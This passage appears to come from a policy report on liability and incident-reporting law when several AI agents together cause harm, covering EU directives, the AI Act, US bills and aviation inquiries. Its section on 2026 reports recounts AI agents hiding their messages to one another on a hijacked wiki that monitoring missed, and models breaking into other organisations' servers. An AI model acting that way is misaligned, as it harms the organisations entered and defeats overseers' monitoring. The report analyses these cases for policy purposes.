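Now suppose that no agent turned the heating off. The thermostat was set to 18°C, and three agents each lowered it by 6 degrees: the energy agent to save power in the evening peak, the letting agent because no guests were due, and the boiler agent to spare a worn part. Any two of these changes would have left the house at 6°C and the pipes intact, but all three left it at 0°C.

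With a joined record, it is clear that the pipes would have survived if any one of the changes had not been made, so each agent's change was a but-for cause. The exceptions deal with missing proof of causation, but *Summers* and *Fairchild* still require a breach of duty, and *Sindell* depends on the sale of a drug that the makers should have known was dangerous. All three companies here may have acted reasonably. If so, none of these exceptions helps, and the homeowner or her insurer bears the loss.

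Her lawyer would therefore look for negligence in how the companies designed the agents. Designing an agent to subtract 6 degrees without checking the current setting is careless if its operator should have expected other agents to use the same thermostat. This argument gets stronger as such arrangements become more common. It would be weaker for a harm like the Amazon price spiral, in which one seller's mark-up was harmless until combined with the other's particular rule.

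The alternative is *strict liability*, which makes a party pay for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. The European Union is about to apply a form of it to software.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. An agent already on the market stays under the 1985 law unless someone substantially modifies the agent later, so courts will apply both laws for years.

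Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claimant has to prove that a product was defective, not that anyone was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive counts software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems explicitly and covers software that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

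#### Products that affect one another

When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider "the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. The preamble gives a smart home as an example. This provision comes closer than the older rules to dealing with interaction harms. The homeowner could argue that the letting agent was defective because its manufacturer should have foreseen that other agents would also lower the temperature. The manufacturer could not rebut this argument by showing that the agent worked perfectly on its own.

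The court must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it supplied the component or agreed to its connection. Merely making a connection technically possible, or failing to forbid it, does not count as agreement. The thermostat's maker would therefore not be liable for a defective agent just because the thermostat accepts outside commands. The claimant could still argue that a thermostat is itself defective if it lets pipes freeze on any agent's instruction.

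#### Who pays, and for what

Liability falls mainly on an agent's manufacturer, which may not be its operator. If the letting firm bought its agent from a software company, the homeowner would claim against the software company. The letting firm would count as a manufacturer if it had developed the agent for its own use, or had substantially modified it and put it into service. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the homeowner can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

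Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. Property used solely for business is excluded, so her house is covered because she also lives there, but it would not be if she only let it to guests. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes and purely financial losses. These limits rule out many of the interaction harms described so far. Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in, nor could drivers recover what they overpaid for fuel or traders their losses from a flash crash. They would have to rely on national law or other EU rules.

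#### Getting the evidence

Once a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in a form that people can understand. According to the preamble, disclosure can include new documents that the defendant compiles from existing evidence. A court might, for example, have a manufacturer turn its raw logs into a timeline of what its agent did.

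The duty covers only the defendant's evidence. Whether a court can order anyone else to disclose evidence depends on national law. This is a serious gap when the manufacturer is the defendant but the operator has the logs, or when a company the claimant hasn't sued holds the missing half of an exchange. This gives her a good reason to sue all three manufacturers at once.

The claimant has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. An operator that keeps logs for only 30 days may have deleted them long before she sues.

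#### What a court may presume

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive provides several presumptions that make this easier. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
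| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use and caused the damage | The defect |
| The product is defective, and damage of this kind is typical of the defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

According to the preamble, a product breaks a safety rule if it lacks logging that the law requires. To show that proof is excessively difficult, a claimant also doesn't have to explain how an AI system works.

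These shortcuts would help the homeowner most if she knew what each agent had done. For the three temperature changes, she could get the settings through disclosure and then argue that failing to check the current temperature is a defect that typically leads to frozen pipes.

The shared login case is harder. If the court found all three agents defective because they lacked a minimum temperature, it might presume that each defect had caused the damage. Each manufacturer would then have to show that its agent was not the cause, much as in *Summers*. But a manufacturer could reply that damage is not typical of a defect in an agent that may have done nothing that night. The last presumption requires a *likely* cause, and it is doubtful that a one-in-three chance is enough. The directive has no special rule for a group of suspects, so national courts will have to settle this.

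Even with every presumption in her favour, she must prove that she suffered damage of a kind the directive covers. She must also connect that damage to an identifiable product well enough to make the claim plausible, and find someone, in the EU or abroad, who is liable for the product. The last step is easier because a distributor becomes liable itself if it can't name its supplier or another responsible company within a month of her request.

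#### One defective product is enough

When two or more companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. A third party's contributing act also doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. If the court found only the letting agent defective, its manufacturer would owe the homeowner the full €30,000, even though the other two agents had lowered the temperature by the same amount. National law would determine whether the manufacturer could recover anything from the other companies.

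An injured person needs to prove much less than an investigator would. She only has to show one defect and a causal link between it and her harm, and nobody has to work out how much each agent contributed.

Among other defences, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was on sale or under its control. Manufacturers may well use this defence when agents interact in a way that nobody has seen before. It would be less persuasive once researchers had published similar failures, and member states may abolish it for some products. A contract can't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, but it can affect who ultimately pays. For example, a small software company can supply a component on condition that the larger manufacturer will not try to recover the damages from it.

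### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered victims whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out, including companies, and applied to claims against firms that use AI as well as those that make it.

The proposal would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose or preserve evidence, in some circumstances even if they were not defendants. It would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

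For harms caused by interacting systems, the disclosure rule would have been more valuable than the presumption. It would have let a claimant who had first tried to get the evidence from the defendant request another operator's records without suing that operator. The presumption covered only the link between a company's carelessness and what its own system did. The claimant would still have had to prove which outputs caused the harm, which is often the harder question when several systems interact.

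The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In its work programme, it gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. That reason is political and doesn't show whether the Commission thought the rules were wrong.

After the hacking incidents of 2026, some politicians want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and argues for a renewed European approach. For now, a company harmed by other companies' agents has to rely on national rules, which differ on who must prove what.

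### The United States in late 2026

The Trump administration wants to rely heavily on lawsuits to regulate AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. The policy can work only if victims can win in court, which several legal scholars doubt.

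#### Where existing law falls short

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is because fault-based liability requires a person or company to have done something wrong. If a developer and an operator both took reasonable care and the agent still broke into a computer, neither may have breached a duty.

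Even careful employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and some scholars would extend this rule to AI agents. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties, so it cannot commit one. The institute suggests that giving agents legal duties would allow the rule to apply.

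Victims also lack evidence. In a summary of its model law on strict liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that nobody outside a few AI companies can prove negligence or a defect, because those companies make the decisions about design, training and safety internally. It adds that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or repair the model. US courts can order extensive disclosure once a lawsuit is under way, so outsiders have a better chance of proving fault than the institute suggests, but a victim needs money and expertise to reach that stage.

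Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that judges have long adapted general principles of liability to new situations. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

The law has begun to adapt in some places. In a case against the software company Workday, a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, which could make Workday liable as well as the employers. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). They can still dispute causation and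 argue that another company's agent was responsible.

#### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had several proposals before it, none of them law:

- **The Hawley–Murphy bill.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking, with both civil and criminal penalties, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley's plan was to hold developers responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.
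- **The CLAIM Act.** This draft by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. Someone harmed by an agent that another person hired is a third party.
- **The AI LEAD Act.** Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims in federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

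Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a product liability bill under which a court could infer, without proof of a specific defect, that a design defect caused the harm. The incident would have to be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it could not be "solely the result of other causes". A court could therefore draw the inference even if another company's agent contributed to the harm.

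A separate draft Senate bill would make a developer and a deployer jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes a similar rule for state laws, covering everyone in an advanced model's value chain, from its developer to the businesses that build on it.

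These proposals mostly divide responsibility among the companies behind a single AI system. If the letting firm's agent floods a house, they help to decide whether the firm or its software supplier should pay. They are less useful for choosing between the letting firm, the energy supplier and the boiler company, which have no contracts with one another and use different software. PYMNTS reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects disputes over agents from different vendors to be the next difficulty. Under strict liability, the homeowner would not need to prove that any of the three companies was careless. But if nobody knows whose agent turned the heating off, she can show only a one-in-three chance that any particular company was responsible. An American court would have to return to the quail hunters' case, Summers v. Tice, to decide whether she wins.

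## What incident-reporting laws ask operators to explain

Incident-reporting laws require a company whose system may have caused serious harm to tell a public authority within days, even if nobody has complained. A victim who sues, by contrast, has to find a defendant and pay for experts before getting any explanation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws, and the US road-safety regulator has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021.

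If every operator involved in an interaction harm filed a full report, an authority could combine the reports much as an investigator combines logs. Whether it would receive them depends on which events count as incidents and how the law defines a cause.

### Article 73 of the AI Act

The EU's broadest AI reporting duty applies to the *provider* of a high-risk AI system, the party that places the system on the market. The *deployer*, which uses the system, has a smaller role. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or act as safety components in the electricity supply.

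A provider must report a *serious incident*. This is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider must also meet a final deadline, counted from the day it becomes aware of the incident.

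| Kind of incident | Latest day for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement that harms people's shared interests in several member states | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

Two days is very little time to find a cause, so the provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate the incident and "the AI system concerned", assess the risk and take corrective action.

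Article 73 refers to the "system" in the singular. Read generously, the duty to investigate an incident includes finding out what other companies' systems did. But the article gives the provider no right to see anyone else's records, and the provider can correct only its own product. A provider that thoroughly explained its own system's behaviour and described the other side as "an external agent" would probably comply.

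The provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters its system and could affect later findings about the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives examples of such alterations, including software updates, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and edited log files. This rule preserves evidence only from companies that report the incident. A company that believes its system played no part has nothing to report, so it can update that system immediately.

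Deployers that identify a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer. Neither the provider nor the deployer has to contact the operator of the other system, even if that operator is about to delete its logs.

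### Whether the duty applies yet

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU's Official Journal published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The postponement doesn't seem to cover Article 73 itself. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the new timetable as one for Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. No court has ruled on this, but the most sensible reading is that Article 73 has applied since August 2026, though nobody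 has to report under it until December 2027.

The guidance is late too. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). It doesn't appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. The draft is visibly unfinished, with several lists ending in empty brackets.

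Fernández Ashman and colleagues were mistaken when they wrote in January 2026 that the guidelines would be "legally binding from August 2026". Article 73 itself is binding, but it describes the guidance as a means "to facilitate compliance", and Commission guidance of this kind doesn't bind companies or courts. National authorities will probably follow it anyway, so its wording is important.

### Three providers and one power cut

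Under paragraph 13 of the draft, a system's malfunction or other incident counts as a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" depended on it, or probably did. This is the but-for test, qualified by a phrase that closely resembles a formula from German criminal law (*der Erfolg in seiner konkreten Gestalt*).

The charging sites illustrate the effect the qualification can have. Three companies' controllers each drew 60 megawatts (MW) from a line that trips above 100 MW, so any two of them would have tripped it. Suppose the power cut also stopped a patient's breathing machine, and the patient died. Suppose too that all three controllers are high-risk systems from different providers, and that Article 73 applies in full.

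Without controller A, the line would still have tripped at 120 MW and the patient would have died at the same moment in the same way, so the death "in its concrete form" would have been identical. A's provider could truthfully state that its system did not cause the death, and so could the other two providers. On this reading, nobody has to report the death, even though the three systems caused it together.

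The Act's list of harms includes the death but not the trip, and a load of 180 MW is not part of how the patient died. This weakens any reply from an authority that the harm was a trip at 180 MW, which needed all three controllers. Counting the load would also make the two-kilowatt kettle at site B a cause again. The qualification works better for physical damage. If 180 MW melted a cable that 120 MW would only have scorched, each controller made a difference to the damage in its concrete form, and all three providers would have to report.

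If each controller had drawn 40 MW, removing any one of them would have kept the line up, so all three providers would owe a report. The draft therefore requires three reports for a small overload and possibly none for a large one.

A provider is unlikely to know the other sites' loads by the deadline. Company A had earlier estimated a 30% chance that exactly one of the other two sites was charging at 60 MW and a 20% chance that both were. The trip rules out that both were idle, so there is a 60% chance that only one was charging. In that case, the line would have stayed up without A. A 60% chance is surely a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, so A's provider has to report.

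If the other companies share logs showing that both were charging, the 60% drops to zero. A's provider therefore has the strongest duty to report while it knows only its own load, and loses that duty when it finds out what happened. A cautious company would still report, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting would have a reason to obtain its rivals' logs.

Besides causation, the duty to report requires "an incident or malfunctioning" of the AI system. The draft describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as well as the documentation states, and it associates an incident with an unplanned deviation in performance. The controllers charged lorries as intended. An authority could call the combined overload unexpected, since the draft's examples include "unexpected system behaviour". But no single controller behaved unexpectedly, and neither did the Amazon booksellers'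 programs.

The draft also limits causation to cases where someone uses the system as intended or misuses it in a foreseeable way, and excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors. It doesn't address whether another company's agent can count as a user under this exclusion. A provider could argue that it can, particularly if the agent sent instructions that no person would have sent.

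If the line had a faulty automatic limiter, the limiter's provider would have no such excuses, because the limiter malfunctioned and the line would have stayed in service if it had worked. The authority would then receive one report, which would give a full account of the limiter but might include nothing about why three sites were drawing 180 MW.

### Sectors with their own rules

A real power cut would probably not lead to an Article 73 report at all. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, it has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The European Commission applies this exception to AI in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, because two directives already require reports there:

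- The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires critical entities, which could include the company that owns the line, to notify an authority within 24 hours of an incident that significantly disrupts an essential service.
- The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. The final report has to include the root cause that probably triggered the incident. But the directive covers events that compromise data or services provided through computer networks, and an overloaded line may not be one.

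Incident-reporting laws apply to the organisations that run the services, and each organisation reports separately. A charging company might be required to describe how its sites lost power, but not to describe anyone else's controller.

As an example of what Article 73 would still cover, the draft describes an AI system that decides whose power to cut in a shortage and keeps cutting off poor areas because it uses a stand-in for household income. The provider would have to report the discrimination, but not a blackout that the same system caused by reacting badly to another company's system.

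Banks and other financial firms report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Under Article 73, they and the makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. Cars, aircraft and marine equipment fall outside Article 73 because they have their own safety laws, some of which provide for official joint inquiries. Article 73 therefore requires the least reporting in the sectors where machines from different operators physically meet.

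### The single-system criticism

Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft assumes a "one-on-one causality map", in which one system fails once and causes one harm, and that this fits badly with harms that build up through many small events. They cite a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers split the job into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's model, Claude, and no single task was clearly a reportable incident. They also point out that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no way to report.

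The draft's four examples of indirect causation support the main objection, because none of them includes a second AI system between the first one and the harm. In each, one AI system misleads a person or organisation that then causes the harm. For example, a system misreads a medical image and a physician makes the wrong diagnosis.

However, two of the critics' best-known examples, German fuel prices and the Flash Crash, would fall outside Article 73 regardless of how the Commission worded the guidance. Fuel-pricing programs and trading algorithms aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so similar events wouldn't normally lead to a report. Requiring reports in such cases would take a change in the law.

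The best reply to the criticism is that the Act's definition already includes indirect causes and does not require the intermediate actor to be human. Suppose a staffing firm's AI system wrongly rates a worker as trained for work at height. A building company's scheduling agent relies on the rating and sends him onto a roof, where he falls and is injured. The rating led indirectly to the injury, so the staffing system's provider has to report it even though another company's agent made the final decision. If the scheduling agent is also high-risk and should have checked the rating, its provider may have to report too.

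Both reports would go to authorities in the country where the worker fell, and national authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission. Officials could therefore combine the two accounts, which neither company could do itself. They can also demand more information, and providers must cooperate.

This reply works well when an error passes from one system to the next. It is much weaker for feedback loops and shared overuse, in which every system may work as intended and each provider may conclude that it has nothing to report, leaving officials with no reports to combine. Even when officials receive several reports, Article 73 doesn't require them to recognise that the reports concern one event or to publish a joint explanation, and it doesn't give the event a common reference number for matching them.

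### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

A separate duty, in Article 55, already applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models, which can do many kinds of task. They must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also describe possible corrective measures. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

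Article 55 of the EU AI Act is vague about what companies have to explain. The Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems, which are finished products, and not for the models inside them. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Under the Code, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The company must describe the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident and analyse the root cause, including which of the model's outputs contributed, what inputs produced them and which safeguards failed.

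Of all the reporting rules here, the Code's comes closest to requiring a causal account that covers more than one system. If another operator's agent sent the message that set off the incident, that message is part of the chain of events and one of the model's inputs. The Code also expects companies to look for incidents outside their own logs, for example in police and media reports, and to make it easy for users and other businesses to report problems. But the root-cause analysis covers only the company's own model. It leaves the other agent's operator to explain why that agent sent the message, and that operator may have no duty to do so.

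The Code also addresses *near misses*, a category that doesn't appear in the Act. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), near misses can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, but they don't have to be reported separately. This could matter for interaction harms, because a feedback loop that somebody stopped in time is good evidence that two systems are dangerous together, yet the record of it would stay mostly with one company.

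### The 2026 reports

The first real tests of Article 55 involved AI agents that got out of control. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report.

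It isn't clear that OpenAI had to file an incident report. Hennis notes that nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped and there was no obvious serious damage to property. Under a recital in the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is one reason to file anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Code has no clear deadline for a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing measurable harm. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay".

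The wiki is an unusual interaction case because one company ran all the agents and could in principle have reconstructed everything they said to each other. The company's monitoring still missed it, and a duty that begins when a provider notices something is little use before then.

OpenAI also told the AI Office about its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

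The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory. OpenAI hadn't planned this one, which weakens the argument that an agent entering another company's servers counts as real-world testing. If Küsters is right, a company might have to report a minor breach by a released model but not a serious breach by an unreleased one. Hugging Face, which held the traces of the intrusion, had no duty under Article 55 because it wasn't the model's provider.

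In another case, the RubyGems incident, OpenAI filed no formal report. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

The Commission followed up on the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, volunteered documents. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

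According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These are sensible questions about how each company controls its own models, but as reported, none requires OpenAI or Anthropic to produce a joint account with the organisations their agents entered. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies.

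### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, the models that take the most computing power to train. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

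The threshold for a critical safety incident is high. One type is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not qualify as this type. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A third is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured.

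The report can be short. It has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it doesn't have to identify a cause. Members of the public can also submit reports, which partly answers Fernández Ashman and colleagues' complaint about the EU draft. An outsider who had found the German wiki could have used such a channel, though it's unclear whether the incident would have met the threshold.

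SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This test suits overdetermined harms better than the EU draft's. At the charging sites, each 60 MW controller supplied a third of the load and surely contributed materially, although the line would have tripped without it. The test would also exclude the kettle. But it only determines which risks count as catastrophic, and a developer whose model meets it still doesn't have to describe the other software.

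New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. The shorter deadline lets officials get involved while more of the evidence still exists. It also leaves developers less time to find out whether anyone else's system was involved, which the Act doesn't require them to do.

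### A robotaxi and a delivery robot

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes under its *Standing General Order*, first issued in 2021. A company must report a crash if its automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, whether or not the system contributed to the crash.

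Under the order, a vehicle is also involved in a crash if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed to another vehicle's collision, or somebody alleges that it did, even if it hit nothing itself. If one company's driverless car brakes sharply and a second company's car swerves into a lorry, both companies may have to report the crash. Neither can avoid reporting by arguing that the crash would have happened anyway.

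A crash on 27 December 2024 showed the order's limits. A Waymo robotaxi turning right in West Hollywood struck a Serve Robotics delivery robot that had just crossed the street. The robot had reached the kerb, backed up slightly and started towards the ramp when the car hit it. Waymo said its car had no passengers, was travelling at about 4 miles per hour on impact, and had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object.

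Under the version of the order then in force, Waymo had to report the collision if it caused any damage, or if somebody alleged that it had. Because nobody was hurt, the collision belonged in a monthly report, due by 15 January 2025. The form records facts such as the place, the time, the vehicle's speed and what it hit, and has space for a short narrative. It doesn't require an analysis of the cause, and a company can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential.

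Serve had no equivalent duty because the order covers motor vehicles, and a robot that travels mainly on pavements isn't one. A city may require reports as a condition of a delivery company's permit, but those reports don't go to NHTSA.

The unanswered questions were about how the car and the robot interacted. Waymo's car may have predicted that the robot would leave the road, and that prediction may have failed when the robot moved backwards. The robot may have failed to detect the turning car, or may have predicted that it would stop. Serve also uses remote staff to help its robots at crossings, so a person's commands may have contributed. Waymo's report could describe only the car's side, and no federal form covered the robot's.

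Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report serious crashes, and monthly reports cover less serious ones only if the property damage exceeds $1,000. A bump at 4 miles per hour might no longer appear in the reports. This saves paperwork, but the reports could miss a series of harmless bumps between the same two kinds of machine, which would be a useful early warning.

### How the duties compare

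The table covers the main rules. "Other operators' systems" means systems that took part in the incident but belong to someone else.

| Rule | Who reports | When | Must they find a cause? | Must they cover other operators' systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Within 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Yes, a likely causal link triggers the report and an investigation follows | No |
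| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Yes under the Code, for their own model | Only where they appear in the chain of events |
| NIS2 Directive | Operators of essential and important services | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month | Yes, the probable root cause | No |
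| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | No | No |
| US crash-reporting order (June 2025 version) | Named makers and operators of automated vehicles | 5 days, or monthly for less serious crashes | No | No, beyond basic facts about what the vehicle hit |

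## Sectors where the law requires a joint investigation

Air accidents and large European blackouts are exceptions to the rule that each operator explains only its own system. For both, the law requires a designated body to explain the whole event, including the conduct of companies that would rather not take part. The UK has passed a similar law for automated vehicles. Some of these bodies have much stronger powers than others, which affects how much they can find out.

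### Air accidents

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The country where an accident happens must investigate it, for the sole purpose of preventing further accidents. The aircraft's country of registration, its operator's home country and the countries of design and manufacture can each appoint an *accredited representative*, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. These representatives may examine the wreckage, attend the reading of the flight recorders and see all the relevant evidence. They also receive a draft of the report and normally have 60 days to comment. If the investigating country rejects a comment, it must append that comment to the report on request.

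When aircraft from two countries collide, neither airline has to persuade the other to share its records, because ICAO's Annex 13 gives the lead investigator control of both sets. With software agents, getting the other party's records has repeatedly been an obstacle. ICAO's standards also require airliners to carry crash-resistant recorders for flight data and cockpit sound, so the records exist. But Annex 13 binds countries, not companies, so each country needs its own law to enforce it.

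In the EU, Regulation 996/2010 governs the investigation of aviation accidents. Every member state must have a permanent investigation authority that is independent of aviation regulators and of anyone else with a conflicting interest. Its investigators can take control of the flight recorders immediately, question witnesses, and demand records from the owner, the operator, the manufacturer, maintenance firms and air traffic control. In some countries a prosecutor may seize the recorders first, but the safety investigators must still get immediate and unlimited access to them. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation can decline to follow it, but must reply within 90 days to say what they have done about it or why they have done nothing.

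In the United States, the NTSB takes custody of the recorders and can subpoena documents and testimony. Under its *party system*, it also invites organisations whose staff, products or activities played a part in the accident to join the investigation if they can contribute technical expertise. After a collision, these would probably include both airlines and the aircraft manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has a right to join. The parties' experts collect facts in groups led by NTSB staff, and parties can't send lawyers or insurers' representatives. The parties may propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the probable cause.

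Under the party system, an airline that helps to establish the facts may later face a lawsuit over them, which is an obvious weakness. Involving several parties offers some protection, because an airline's engineers have a strong incentive to notice if the manufacturer omits an awkward test result. That would be particularly useful for interaction harms, where each operator gains if the other's system looks responsible.

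### The Überlingen collision

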